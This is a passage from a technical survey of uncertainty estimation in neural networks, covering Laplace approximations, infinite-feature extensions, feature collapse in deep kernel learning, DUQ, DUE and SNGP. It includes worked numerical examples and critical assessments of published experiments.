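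Theorem 2.3 extends the result to a Gaussian over all the weights. The logit is not a linear function of the weights in earlier layers, so the proof replaces the logit with its linear approximation at the mean weights. The variance of this approximation is dᵀ Σ d, where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. In the last region of the ray, d also grows in proportion to s, so the same cancellation occurs. On a toy dataset, this version kept the area of high confidence closer to the training points than the last-layer version did.

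### Getting the Gaussian from a trained network

The Laplace approximation supplies μ and Σ without retraining. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data, which here is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ₀² for each weight. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the most probable weights given this prior and the data, and the Laplace approximation uses them as the mean μ. The covariance comes from how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from μ:

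Σ = (I / σ₀² + H)⁻¹

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, summed over the training set. For a two-class output layer, H is the sum of p(1 − p) h hᵀ over the training inputs, where p is the predicted probability and h is the feature vector. Curvature is therefore high and variance low in directions where the training features are large, while the variance stays at its prior value in directions where the training features have no component.

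Suppose the prior variance is 4 and the training data give a curvature of 0.75 along one feature. The variance of that weight is 1 / (1/4 + 0.75) = 1. A second feature is zero on every training input, so its weight keeps a variance of 4, and weight decay pulls its mean to 0. Suppose also that the first weight has mean 2. If only the first feature grows, the confidence tends to 0.96, as before. If both features grow equally, the mean of the logit is the same but its variance is five times as large, and the confidence tends to 0.81. If only the second feature grows, the confidence is 0.5.

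This explains how noise can receive low confidence even though confidence need not fall along any single ray. Noise may activate combinations of features that the training images did not.

The softened logit is zero exactly when m is zero. Since the Laplace approximation keeps the trained weights as the mean, the decision boundary of a two-class network does not move, and its accuracy stays the same. With more classes, each logit can have its own variance, and so its own divisor, which means the ranking of the classes may change.

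The prior variance σ₀² controls the strength of the correction. As σ₀² goes to 0, so does Σ, and the predictions become those of the original network. Raising σ₀² lowers confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In principle the weight decay used in training fixes σ₀², but people often tune it afterwards. Tuning it only on held-out familiar data would ignore how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose σ₀² to give high probability to the correct labels of held-out images and, with a weight of 0.25 on this second goal, to spread the probabilities evenly on images of uniform noise.

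### How well it works on images

The first test on images used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four datasets, along with 2,000 images of uniform noise whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. The ordinary network for the CIFAR-10 pair had an average confidence of 98.9% on this noise, compared with 96.3% on real test images, and its AUROC was 11.3%. Last-layer Laplace reduced the confidence on noise to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 99.5%. But it also reduced confidence on the test images to 76.4%, although the predicted classes did not change.

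The second test used all the classes and multiplied the noise by 2,000. Theorems 2.3 and 2.4 are about two classes, so they do not cover this test. The table gives average confidence, with the AUROC in brackets. The last column is for a Laplace approximation over all layers with a compressed covariance matrix.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
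| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| House numbers | 62.5% (95.8%) | 45.9% (96.4%) | 43.0% (94.8%) |
| Photographs of scenes | 74.5% (91.9%) | 57.4% (92.7%) | 47.6% (92.2%) |
| Scaled noise, CIFAR-10 network | 98.7% (10.9%) | 17.4% (100.0%) | 61.8% (87.6%) |
| Scaled noise, MNIST network | 100.0% (0.1%) | 99.9% (9.6%) | 55.6% (97.3%) |

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, but the last row contradicts this for last-layer Laplace. The MNIST network remained 99.9% confident on scaled noise, even though the tuning had used unscaled noise. A limit on confidence just below one would produce this result.

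On real photographs, last-layer Laplace lowered confidence by about 17 percentage points on both unfamiliar sets, which is useful if someone acts on the confidence value itself. But it hardly changed which images looked more unusual than others, as the AUROC rose by less than one percentage point.

The method requires little computation. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer version in the table. The method can also be combined with other fixes, including ACET, the training on worst-case noise that Hein and colleagues proposed.

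### Infinitely many extra features

The confidence levels off above 0.5 because the logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. For z to fall to zero, the variance must grow faster than s². No finite set of ReLU features can do this, since each feature grows at most in proportion to s. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) solved the problem by adding infinitely many features with random, untrained weights.

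Take a single positive input x. The feature ReLU(x − c) is zero until x reaches c and then grows in a straight line. With a random weight, it contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². Now place such features at evenly spaced values of c, and reduce the variance of each weight in proportion to the spacing. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the sum of the contributions becomes an integral:

variance at x = a × (integral of (x − c)² for c from 0 to x) = a x³ / 3

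where a is a constant that sets the overall scale. The variance is cubic because the number of active features also increases with x. The method mirrors this construction for negative inputs and averages it over all input coordinates. The result is a Gaussian process with mean zero, whose variance is simply added to v.

The extension has zero mean, so it does not change the mean logits. It adds almost no variance near the origin, so predictions near the training data barely change if the inputs are centred and scaled. Far away, the mean grows like s and the standard deviation like s^1.5, so z shrinks like 1/√s. Theorem 4 of the follow-up shows that, under the tangent approximation and a multi-class version of the softened logit, the probability of each class tends to 1/C for any number of classes C.

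The decline can be slow. Suppose we add a variance of 0.01x³ to the one-feature example with weight variance 1, where x is the feature. The confidence rises from 0.84 at x = 1 to 0.95 at x = 10, then falls to 0.91 at x = 100, 0.72 at x = 1,000 and 0.58 at x = 10,000.

Unfamiliar photographs have ordinary pixel values, so an extension in pixel space has little effect on them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added infinitely many features to the outputs of the hidden layers, and tested the result on five unfamiliar datasets for each network. The average FPR95 fell from 24.8% with last-layer Laplace to 3.6% with the extension on MNIST, and from 29.8% to 24.2% on CIFAR-10.

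These figures come from a version tuned partly on blurred noise images. With tuning only on familiar data, the FPR95 was 3.9% on MNIST but 29.6% on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the CIFAR-10 gain depended on the noise images. Tuning on noise also made calibration slightly worse on familiar images. Each layer has only one scale for its extra variance, and a scale large enough to flag unusual inputs also adds variance for training data close to them.

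### Whether the last layer is enough

Recent comparisons differ on how much is lost by treating only the last layer as uncertain. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared Gaussian distributions over the last layer with distributions over all weights, using the tangent approximation for both, and found no practical loss. On image datasets up to the size of ImageNet, neither was consistently better at flagging errors or unfamiliar images.

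They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. The variance of its predictions separated correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82 when only the last layer's weights were uncertain and 0.84 when all layers' weights were, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours, compared with 2.55 hours for the all-layer version.

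Their theory covers randomly initialised networks, and in it the full version fits better in one case, when there are far more training points than features. In their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. Ensembles of separately trained networks performed best on the image tasks where it was feasible to run them. This agrees with Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, which reports that training several whole networks gives the strongest uncertainty estimates.

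In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the weights of earlier layers. Their correction uses the last-layer features to estimate the contribution of those weights, and they prove that it never lowers the variance.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC of a Bayesian last layer from 0.88 to 0.91 on images of house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. Last-layer Laplace scored 0.84 and 0.55 on the same two datasets. The correction's gains are only modestly larger than the statistical error, so the image results do not strongly contradict those of Wilson and colleagues.

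The correction made a much larger difference in a task where a program had to find a rare, highly rewarding action by trial and error. In the hardest version, it cut the program's regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best possible choices would have, from 55.8% to 21.8% of the regret from random guessing. The size of the uncertainty matters in such a task because it determines how much the program explores.

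Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee that a model can detect unfamiliar data either. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) extended the softened logit to many classes by applying it to each class separately and rescaling the results to add up to one. With last-layer Laplace on ImageNet, this gave a calibration error (ECE) of 0.010, compared with 0.015 from averaging 1,000 random draws. Yet the best AUROC for separating normal images from corrupted ones was only 0.64, though a low score is partly to be expected because the corruptions were mild.

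Theorem 2.4 also treats the feature extractor as fixed, so uncertainty about the last layer's weights cannot distinguish two inputs with the same features. The correction of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues has the same limitation because it multiplies the same feature vector by a fixed matrix. A Gaussian over all the weights could in principle distinguish the two inputs, since the gradients for the earlier weights also depend on the activations in the earlier layers. The benchmarks of Wilson and colleagues showed no overall gain from those gradients, but they did not separately test inputs whose final features are the same.

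## Feature collapse in networks with a Gaussian process on top

A Gaussian process (GP) that takes a network's features as its inputs can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the feature extractor keeps them apart from the training data. In practice, these models often gave poor uncertainty estimates. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to feature collapse and proposed a constraint on the feature extractor to prevent it.

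### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning avoids comparing photographs pixel by pixel and measures the distance between their feature vectors instead:

k(x, x') = k_base(h(x), h(x'))

Here k_base is an ordinary kernel, such as the RBF kernel. The feature extractor's weights become parameters of the kernel, and training adjusts them together with the kernel's length scale and the noise level. A prediction takes one pass through the network.

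An exact GP with n training points has to invert an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. GPs for larger training sets therefore summarise the data with m inducing points, which are artificial inputs whose positions and values are adjusted during training. This reduces the time to roughly m²n. SV-DKL, a method from 2016, places the inducing points on a regular grid. GPDNN, from 2017, doesn't restrict their positions but first compresses the features to 25 numbers.

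### A plane squeezed onto a line

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated the problem with points in a plane, where each of the two classes formed a round cluster. They trained a network on these points, then passed a grid of other points through its feature extractor. They marked one grid point, well away from both clusters, with a star.

The unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, which put the star on top of one class's features. A GP on these features would treat the star as a typical member of that class. A second network, with a constraint described below, kept the points roughly in their original arrangement, and the star stayed apart.

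This can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the clusters are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the star is at (2, 6), and the network keeps only the first coordinate. That coordinate separates the clusters, but it gives the star the same feature as the centre of the second cluster. With a single noise-free training point at (2, 0) and the RBF kernel, the GP's variance at the star is almost 1 if the GP uses both coordinates and exactly 0 if it uses only the first.

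### The log determinant

Training a GP usually means maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions that the GP allows. In regression, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where K is the kernel matrix of the training points, σ² is the noise variance and y is the vector of labels. The second term measures how well the model fits the data. The first is a complexity penalty based on the determinant of the matrix, and early work on deep kernels expected it to prevent overfitting.

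Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed why it may not. Suppose the kernel has an adjustable overall scale s², so that the kernel matrix is s²K̂ and the noise variance is s²ν. Let Q = yᵀ(K̂ + νI)⁻¹y. With N training points, training then minimises

(N/2) log s² + ½ log|K̂ + νI| + Q / (2s²)

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = Q/N. The last term, the data fit, then equals N/2 whatever the features are. Ober and colleagues concluded that a flexible kernel improves its score mainly by reducing the log determinant, which it can do by making the training points highly correlated. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used this argument to explain feature collapse.

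Two training points are enough to show the effect. Let r be the distance between their features, ρ = exp(−r²/2) their kernel value, and ν = 0.01. The matrix K̂ + νI has rows (1.01, ρ) and (ρ, 1.01), so its determinant is

1.01² − ρ²

This falls from 1.00 at r = 2 to 0.02 at r = 0. A deep kernel can lower it by moving the features together, whereas the inputs to a standard GP are fixed.

### What the log determinant leaves out

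The inventors of deep kernel learning disputed this argument in a reply, *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that s² is not a constant. It equals Q/N, and Q depends on both the features and the labels. After substituting it, the quantity to minimise is

(N/2) log(Q/N) + ½ log|K̂ + νI|

plus a constant, so a measure of data fit has returned through the first term. In the example with two points, Q is 2/(1.01 + ρ) if both labels are 1, and 2/(1.01 − ρ) if the labels are 1 and −1. The table shows the resulting cost, without the constant.

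| Distance r | Half the log determinant | Cost, same label | Cost, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | −1.75 | −2.45 | 2.45 |
| 0 | −1.95 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

The log determinant falls as the points move together, whatever their labels, while the full loss falls only if the labels agree. So the reply is right that the log determinant need not dominate, but the objective still rewards a network for merging training points with the same label.

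Wilson, Hu and colleagues add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. With an ordinary RBF kernel, for example, a huge length scale would reduce the log determinant and make GP fits look almost like straight lines. In practice, the data-fit term prevents this.

Neither version of the argument fully explains the star, either. The determinant contains only training points, so nothing in the objective directly pulls an unfamiliar input towards a class. The explanation must also assume that a network which discards some difference between training inputs will often discard the same difference in new inputs. This is plausible, and it happened with the two clusters, but the proof by van Amersfoort and colleagues does not establish it.

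The algebra also applies directly only to regression, as Ober and colleagues acknowledge. Classifiers need an approximation to the marginal likelihood, in which the corresponding log determinant is computed at the inducing points.

### Better marginal likelihood, worse predictions

In experiments that do not depend on the disputed step, Ober and colleagues fitted a small deep kernel to 200 points with one-dimensional inputs. The fitted curve was jagged, and it was very inaccurate outside the data. The model also overfitted more than the same network trained with squared error. The kernel gave nearly every pair of points a correlation close to 1. Runs that ended with less correlation also had a worse marginal likelihood.

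On larger datasets, training on small random batches reduced the overfitting. In one test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43, but the average log-probability of the correct ages in the test set fell from −4.7 to −10.4. The typical error in the predicted age fell slightly, so mainly the uncertainty estimates got worse.

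Averaging over many settings of the network's weights removed the problem on the 200 points. This takes much more computation, so the researchers had to use a less demanding approximation for images. Wilson, Hu and colleagues agree that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data. They list several remedies, including training the network, then freezing it before fitting the GP.

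These results show that deep kernels can overfit, which is a failure on familiar data. They don't measure how often the network maps unfamiliar inputs to familiar features.

### Discarding information without a Gaussian process

Feature collapse can also happen in an ordinary classifier. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term, gives an example with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x_1, apart from occasional noise. The most accurate classifier ignores x_2, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0).

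Whether this is a mistake depends on what x_2 means. A value of 1,000 should probably raise an alarm if both numbers are medical measurements, but the classifier is right to ignore x_2 if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them which case applies. Forcing a network to preserve every difference can also make classification harder, because many differences are irrelevant.

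Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already shown that a classifier can ignore much of the information in an image and still perform well. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers served as the logits and the rest were not used for classification. Its error rate was 29.5%, slightly better than the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18.

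The researchers then combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first. A gradient-based search found similar pairs for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately equal logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward a network for using all the information about the class once some of it is sufficient. They constructed these images deliberately, so the experiment proves that very different images can share the same logits but does not show how often this happens with natural photographs.

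It also shows that preserving information in the features is not enough for estimating uncertainty. The invertible network preserves all the information in its input, but its logits don't depend on most of it. An uncertainty estimate has to use the parts of the features that the classification does not need.

### DUQ and the gradient penalty

The 2020 paper's own method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with a comparison between the features and one centroid for each class. Class c has a learned matrix W_c and a centroid e_c with n coordinates. Its score is

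K_c = exp(−|W_c h(x) − e_c|² / (2nσ²))

where σ is a length scale. For CIFAR-10 the researchers used σ = 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in every coordinate then gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The prediction is the class with the highest score, and the model is uncertain when even that score is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not add up to one, so they can all be close to zero.

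Training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others. Each centroid is updated as a slowly changing moving average of its class's transformed features. This update rule helped solve an instability that had made earlier networks of this type hard to train.

This pulls the training features towards their centroids but places no condition on unfamiliar inputs. DUQ therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

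λ (|∇_x Σ_c K_c|² − 1)²

The gradient ∇_x measures how quickly the sum of the scores changes with the input. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too small or too large. With this penalty, DUQ was confident only near the training points on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Without it, or with a one-sided version that discouraged only large gradients, areas of high confidence extended far beyond the data.

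On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers (SVHN) from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ without the penalty was worse at detecting house numbers than the method it was meant to replace. The researchers chose the penalty weight λ by checking how well the uncertainty identified mistakes on familiar images, without using any house numbers.

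The benefit was less clear for a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Its AUROC rose from 0.948 to 0.955 with a small penalty but fell to 0.932 with the penalty weight used for CIFAR-10.

It is not obvious why the penalty works, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty constrains the gradient of a single number, so at each input it controls sensitivity in only one direction. If the sum of the scores changes exactly as x_1 does over some region, the sum's gradient has length 1 and the penalty is zero, even if none of the scores depends on x_2.

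The penalty also slows training and is hard to scale. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 103 seconds with it, compared with 21 seconds for a softmax network. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a larger network. It attributes this to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalization instead. Researchers still use DUQ as a baseline, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes it with the original penalty.

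### Other ways to keep features apart

The aim of all these constraints is a distance-preserving, or bi-Lipschitz, feature extractor. This means that there are two positive constants, L_1 and L_2, such that for any two inputs

L_1 |x − x'| ≤ |h(x) − h(x')| ≤ L_2 |x − x'|

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which helps the network generalise.

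Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of each layer's weights, and therefore how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. This alone gives only an upper bound, which even a layer that maps everything to zero satisfies. The lower bound comes from residual connections, where each block adds its output to its input. If that output changes slowly enough as the input changes, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs.

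The 2021 paper combined this constraint with a GP and called the result deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). The researchers also limited the batch normalization layers, because these too can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks.

DUE does not fully guarantee that distances are preserved. Its networks reduce image resolution at several points, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are not bi-Lipschitz. For CIFAR-10, they also let each layer stretch distances by a factor of up to about 3, the lowest limit that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With that limit, the part that a block adds to its input x could in principle be −x, which would cancel the input completely.

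Invertible networks avoid feature collapse because they never map two different inputs to the same features. With a suitable design, they can guarantee both bounds. But they cannot shrink the image between layers, so they need far more memory. In the DUQ work, an invertible feature extractor gave good results on the two crescents but could not achieve both high accuracy and good uncertainty estimates on larger datasets.

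A simpler approach is to pass the raw input to the output layer alongside the features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, does this with the combined vector [h(x), x]. The squared distance between two such vectors is

|h(x) − h(x')|² + |x − x'|²

which is never less than |x − x'|². The lower bound therefore holds with L_1 = 1 even if h maps every input to the same point.

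The researchers tested the change on predicting how long people would watch short videos. Adding the raw input to a network with spectral normalization reduced the average negative log-probability of the correct answers from 1.404 to 1.372 and the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. They attribute the gain to restoring flexibility that spectral normalization had removed. The comparison did not test detection of unfamiliar inputs.

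The guarantee would probably be of little use for photographs, because the raw input brings back distance in pixel space, which deep kernel learning was meant to avoid. A photograph of a boat and a new photograph of a duck are both far from every training image in pixel space.

Another possibility is to leave the network unchanged and use its earlier layers, which may still contain information the last layer has lost. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, 2026) consider data in which one input determines the average outcome and another determines how noisy it is. A network trained only to predict the average can discard the second input. They estimated the noise from intermediate layers, using held-out data, and this worked at least as well as training networks to predict the average and the noise together from the start. Their work concerns aleatoric uncertainty,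 but the same loss of information could affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### CIFAR-10 against house numbers

To measure the effect of the constraint, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SV-DKL and GPDNN on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the models' uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 in brackets.

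| Method | VGG-19, no constraint | Wide ResNet, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 (93.6%) | 0.959 (95.7%) |
| GPDNN | 0.876 (93.7%) | 0.958 (95.6%) |

The constrained version of GPDNN is DUE. Without the constraint, SV-DKL did no better than guessing, even though it classified familiar images well.

The researchers conclude that the constraint is crucial, but their comparison also changes the network. VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections and is less accurate than the Wide ResNet. In the same paper, an ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalization scored 0.932, only 0.026 below DUE and well above both VGG-19 results. It will remain unclear how much of the improvement comes from the constraint until someone tests a GP on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization under the same conditions.

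Feature collapse is also unlikely to fully explain the score of 0.498. GPDNN used the same type of network, again without a constraint, and scored 0.876. The two methods trained their networks separately, so the features may have differed, but the way each method fits its GP may also have affected the scores.

The DUQ experiment is better evidence for a constraint because it used the same network with and without the penalty. The score was 0.066 higher with the penalty, which is much smaller than the largest difference in the table, and the score without the penalty varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.032).

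DUE compared well with other methods on the same task. With a Wide ResNet, DUQ scored 0.940 and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.967. DUE needed only ten inducing points and took about 4% longer to train than the softmax network.

DUE also works for regression. In a test based on data from a health programme for infants, models predicted how much each child would benefit from treatment and referred 10% of the cases to an expert. DUE's error was 0.91 when the referred cases were chosen at random and 0.48 when they were the most uncertain. An ensemble of five networks had errors of 1.14 and 0.76, respectively.

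A later paper, *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same constraint, mainly to prevent overfitting. It uses residual connections and spectral normalization in the deep kernel of a model that predicts thousands of related quantities at once.

### Neural collapse is something else

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, which appears late in the training of many classifiers. In neural collapse, the features of each class converge on their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the weights of the output layer align with these means. Neural collapse concerns training inputs from the same class, whereas feature collapse also includes unfamiliar inputs whose features end up among those of training inputs.

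Neural collapse and feature collapse can each happen without the other. If all the ducks have nearly the same features and the boat's features are somewhere else, there is neural collapse, but the boat is easy to detect. The boat can also be hard to detect without neural collapse, when the ducks' features are widely scattered and the boat's features lie among them. The example with two training points is closer to neural collapse, since merging points that share a label improves the training objective there.

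Packing each class's feature vectors closely together could make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect by leaving more empty space between classes, but could make them harder to detect if the network does it by discarding differences that would have set those inputs apart. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this with CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores and was tested on house numbers, CIFAR-100 images and noise.

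CenterLoss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray concludes that overly tight clusters harm detection. The evidence is weak, because the comparison used one training run of each version. Over five runs, the average AUROC of the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The detector's training data also included other images of house numbers and noise, so two of the three test sets are closer to that data than they appear.

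Ray also cites Haas and colleagues (2022), who found that scaling all feature vectors to the same length made neural collapse happen sooner and improved detection. Ray's own detector uses this scaling too. So tight classes do not seem harmful in themselves, and the compactness of the training features does not reliably predict where the network will map unfamiliar inputs.

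## The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process

DUE took its constraint on the feature extractor from an earlier method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory and experiments. SNGP limits how much the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier can stretch distances, and it replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

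### The safest prediction without information

Liu and colleagues begin their argument for SNGP by choosing a loss. They use strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that only the true probabilities minimise in expectation, such as the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Calibration error is unsuitable because a classifier can bring it to zero while ignoring its input. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each class 10% is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

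The training data show how labels behave for inputs from the same source, but the labels of other inputs could follow any pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. With the logarithmic loss, the worst case occurs when the correct label is the one with the smallest predicted probability. The smallest of K probabilities that add up to one is at most 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least log K, and only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum. With two classes, the uniform prediction has a loss of 0.69 whichever label is correct, whereas a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 if the less probable label is correct. The researchers prove the same result for a broad family of scoring rules.

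Now let q be the probability that the input x belongs to the training domain. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then a mixture:

p(y | x) = q × p_train(y | x) + (1 − q) × 1/K

Here p_train is what the classifier learned from its training data. Suppose the bird classifier gives the boat a probability of 0.98 for "waterbird", but q is only 0.2. The mixture gives 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

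The proof shows only that the best prediction depends on q. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a model needs a good notion of distance from the training data. Distance is a plausible way to estimate q, but a model could also estimate it in other ways, for example with a second classifier trained to recognise outliers.

Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier that has a class for trucks. The pickup truck counts as unfamiliar, but a prediction that favours "truck" is more sensible than a uniform one.

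### The definition of distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some summary u of its prediction, such as the variance, has the form

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function and d is the average distance from x to the training points, under a metric suited to the data. For sentences, a suitable metric would measure differences in meaning instead of counting the words that differ.

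They present the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as a model that satisfies this definition, but it doesn't literally satisfy it. Suppose the training points are −3 and 3. The average distance to them is 3 from both the training point at 3 and the midpoint at 0, yet the GP's variance is 0 at the training point and almost 1 at the midpoint. The 2020 version of the definition averages squared distances, which is worse here because it puts the training point further from the data (18) than the midpoint (9).

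*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) defines distance awareness in terms of distance to the nearest training point, which is closer to what the argument requires.

An ordinary output layer is not distance-aware under either definition, because its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. SNGP is meant to combine an output layer that responds to distances between feature vectors with a feature extractor that keeps those distances in line with distances between inputs.

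### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues designed SNGP for networks made of residual blocks, each of which computes x + g(x). During training, the method caps the largest singular value λ of each weight matrix W inside g. After every update, it estimates λ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. One such step per update is enough in practice. If λ exceeds a chosen cap c, the method replaces W with (c/λ)W. With c = 6, a matrix with λ = 12 has its weights halved, and a matrix with λ = 4 is unchanged.

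The output layer approximates a GP with random Fourier features. It turns the feature vector h into D new features,

φ_j = √(2/D) × cos(w_j · h + b_j)

where each w_j comes from a standard Gaussian distribution and each b_j is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Training never changes these random numbers. In most of the experiments D was 1,024.

This approximates a GP because, for two inputs x and x' with features h and h', φ(x) · φ(x') is close to the RBF kernel when D is large. The identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B) splits each product of cosines in φ(x) · φ(x') into two terms. The random angle b_j cancels in the first term and makes the second average to zero. The first term, cos(w_j · (h − h')), averages over the Gaussian w_j to the RBF kernel, exp(−|h − h'|²/2). A linear model on φ(x), with a Gaussian prior on its weights, therefore behaves approximately like the GP.

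Each logit is now φ(x) · β, where β is a vector of trainable weights. Training finds β and the hidden weights together by ordinary gradient descent. In the last pass through the training data, the method also computes the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance of β. For two classes it is

Σ⁻¹ = I + sum over training inputs of p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where p_i is the predicted probability. The method adds the terms batch by batch and inverts the matrix once at the end.

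SNGP uses the same last-layer Laplace approximation as Kristiadi and colleagues, but with cosine features in place of ReLU features. ReLU features grow without limit as an input moves away from the data along a ray, but a cosine never exceeds 1, so SNGP's logits are bounded for any input.

When there are many classes, SNGP uses one shared matrix, with the largest class probability as p_i, because a separate matrix for each class would take too much memory. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, separate matrices would hold about a billion numbers.

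At test time, the method softens the logits with the formula of Kristiadi and colleagues, using one variance v = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x) for all classes:

adjusted logit = logit / √(1 + (π/8) v)

Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 4, which normally gives a confidence of 0.98. With v = 10, the gap shrinks to 1.8 and the confidence to 0.86. With v = 100, the confidence is 0.65. The predicted class never changes, because all the logits are divided by the same number.

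If the feature extractor preserves distances, an input far from the training data has logits near zero and a variance near the maximum, as in an exact GP. The prediction is then nearly uniform, as the worst-case argument requires.

### Two moons

To test the two changes separately, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a residual network on two interlocking crescents of points. A third group of points, away from both crescents, served as unfamiliar data.

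The ordinary network mapped familiar and unfamiliar points close together and assigned high confidence to both. Spectral normalization alone improved the arrangement of the features, but the ordinary output layer still gave high confidence far from the crescents. The GP layer alone responded to distance between features, but the unfamiliar points' features were too close to those of the training points, so confidence near the unfamiliar points remained high. Only the version with both changes had low confidence everywhere away from the crescents.

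SNGP's map of uncertainty looked much like the map from an exact GP applied directly to the inputs. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents. All ten networks can be wrongly confident in the same region far from the training data, and averaging their predictions does not correct that.

The result is clear, but the inputs had only two coordinates, and straight-line distance was an obvious measure of how unusual a point was, while photographs have no such obvious measure.

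### Results on images

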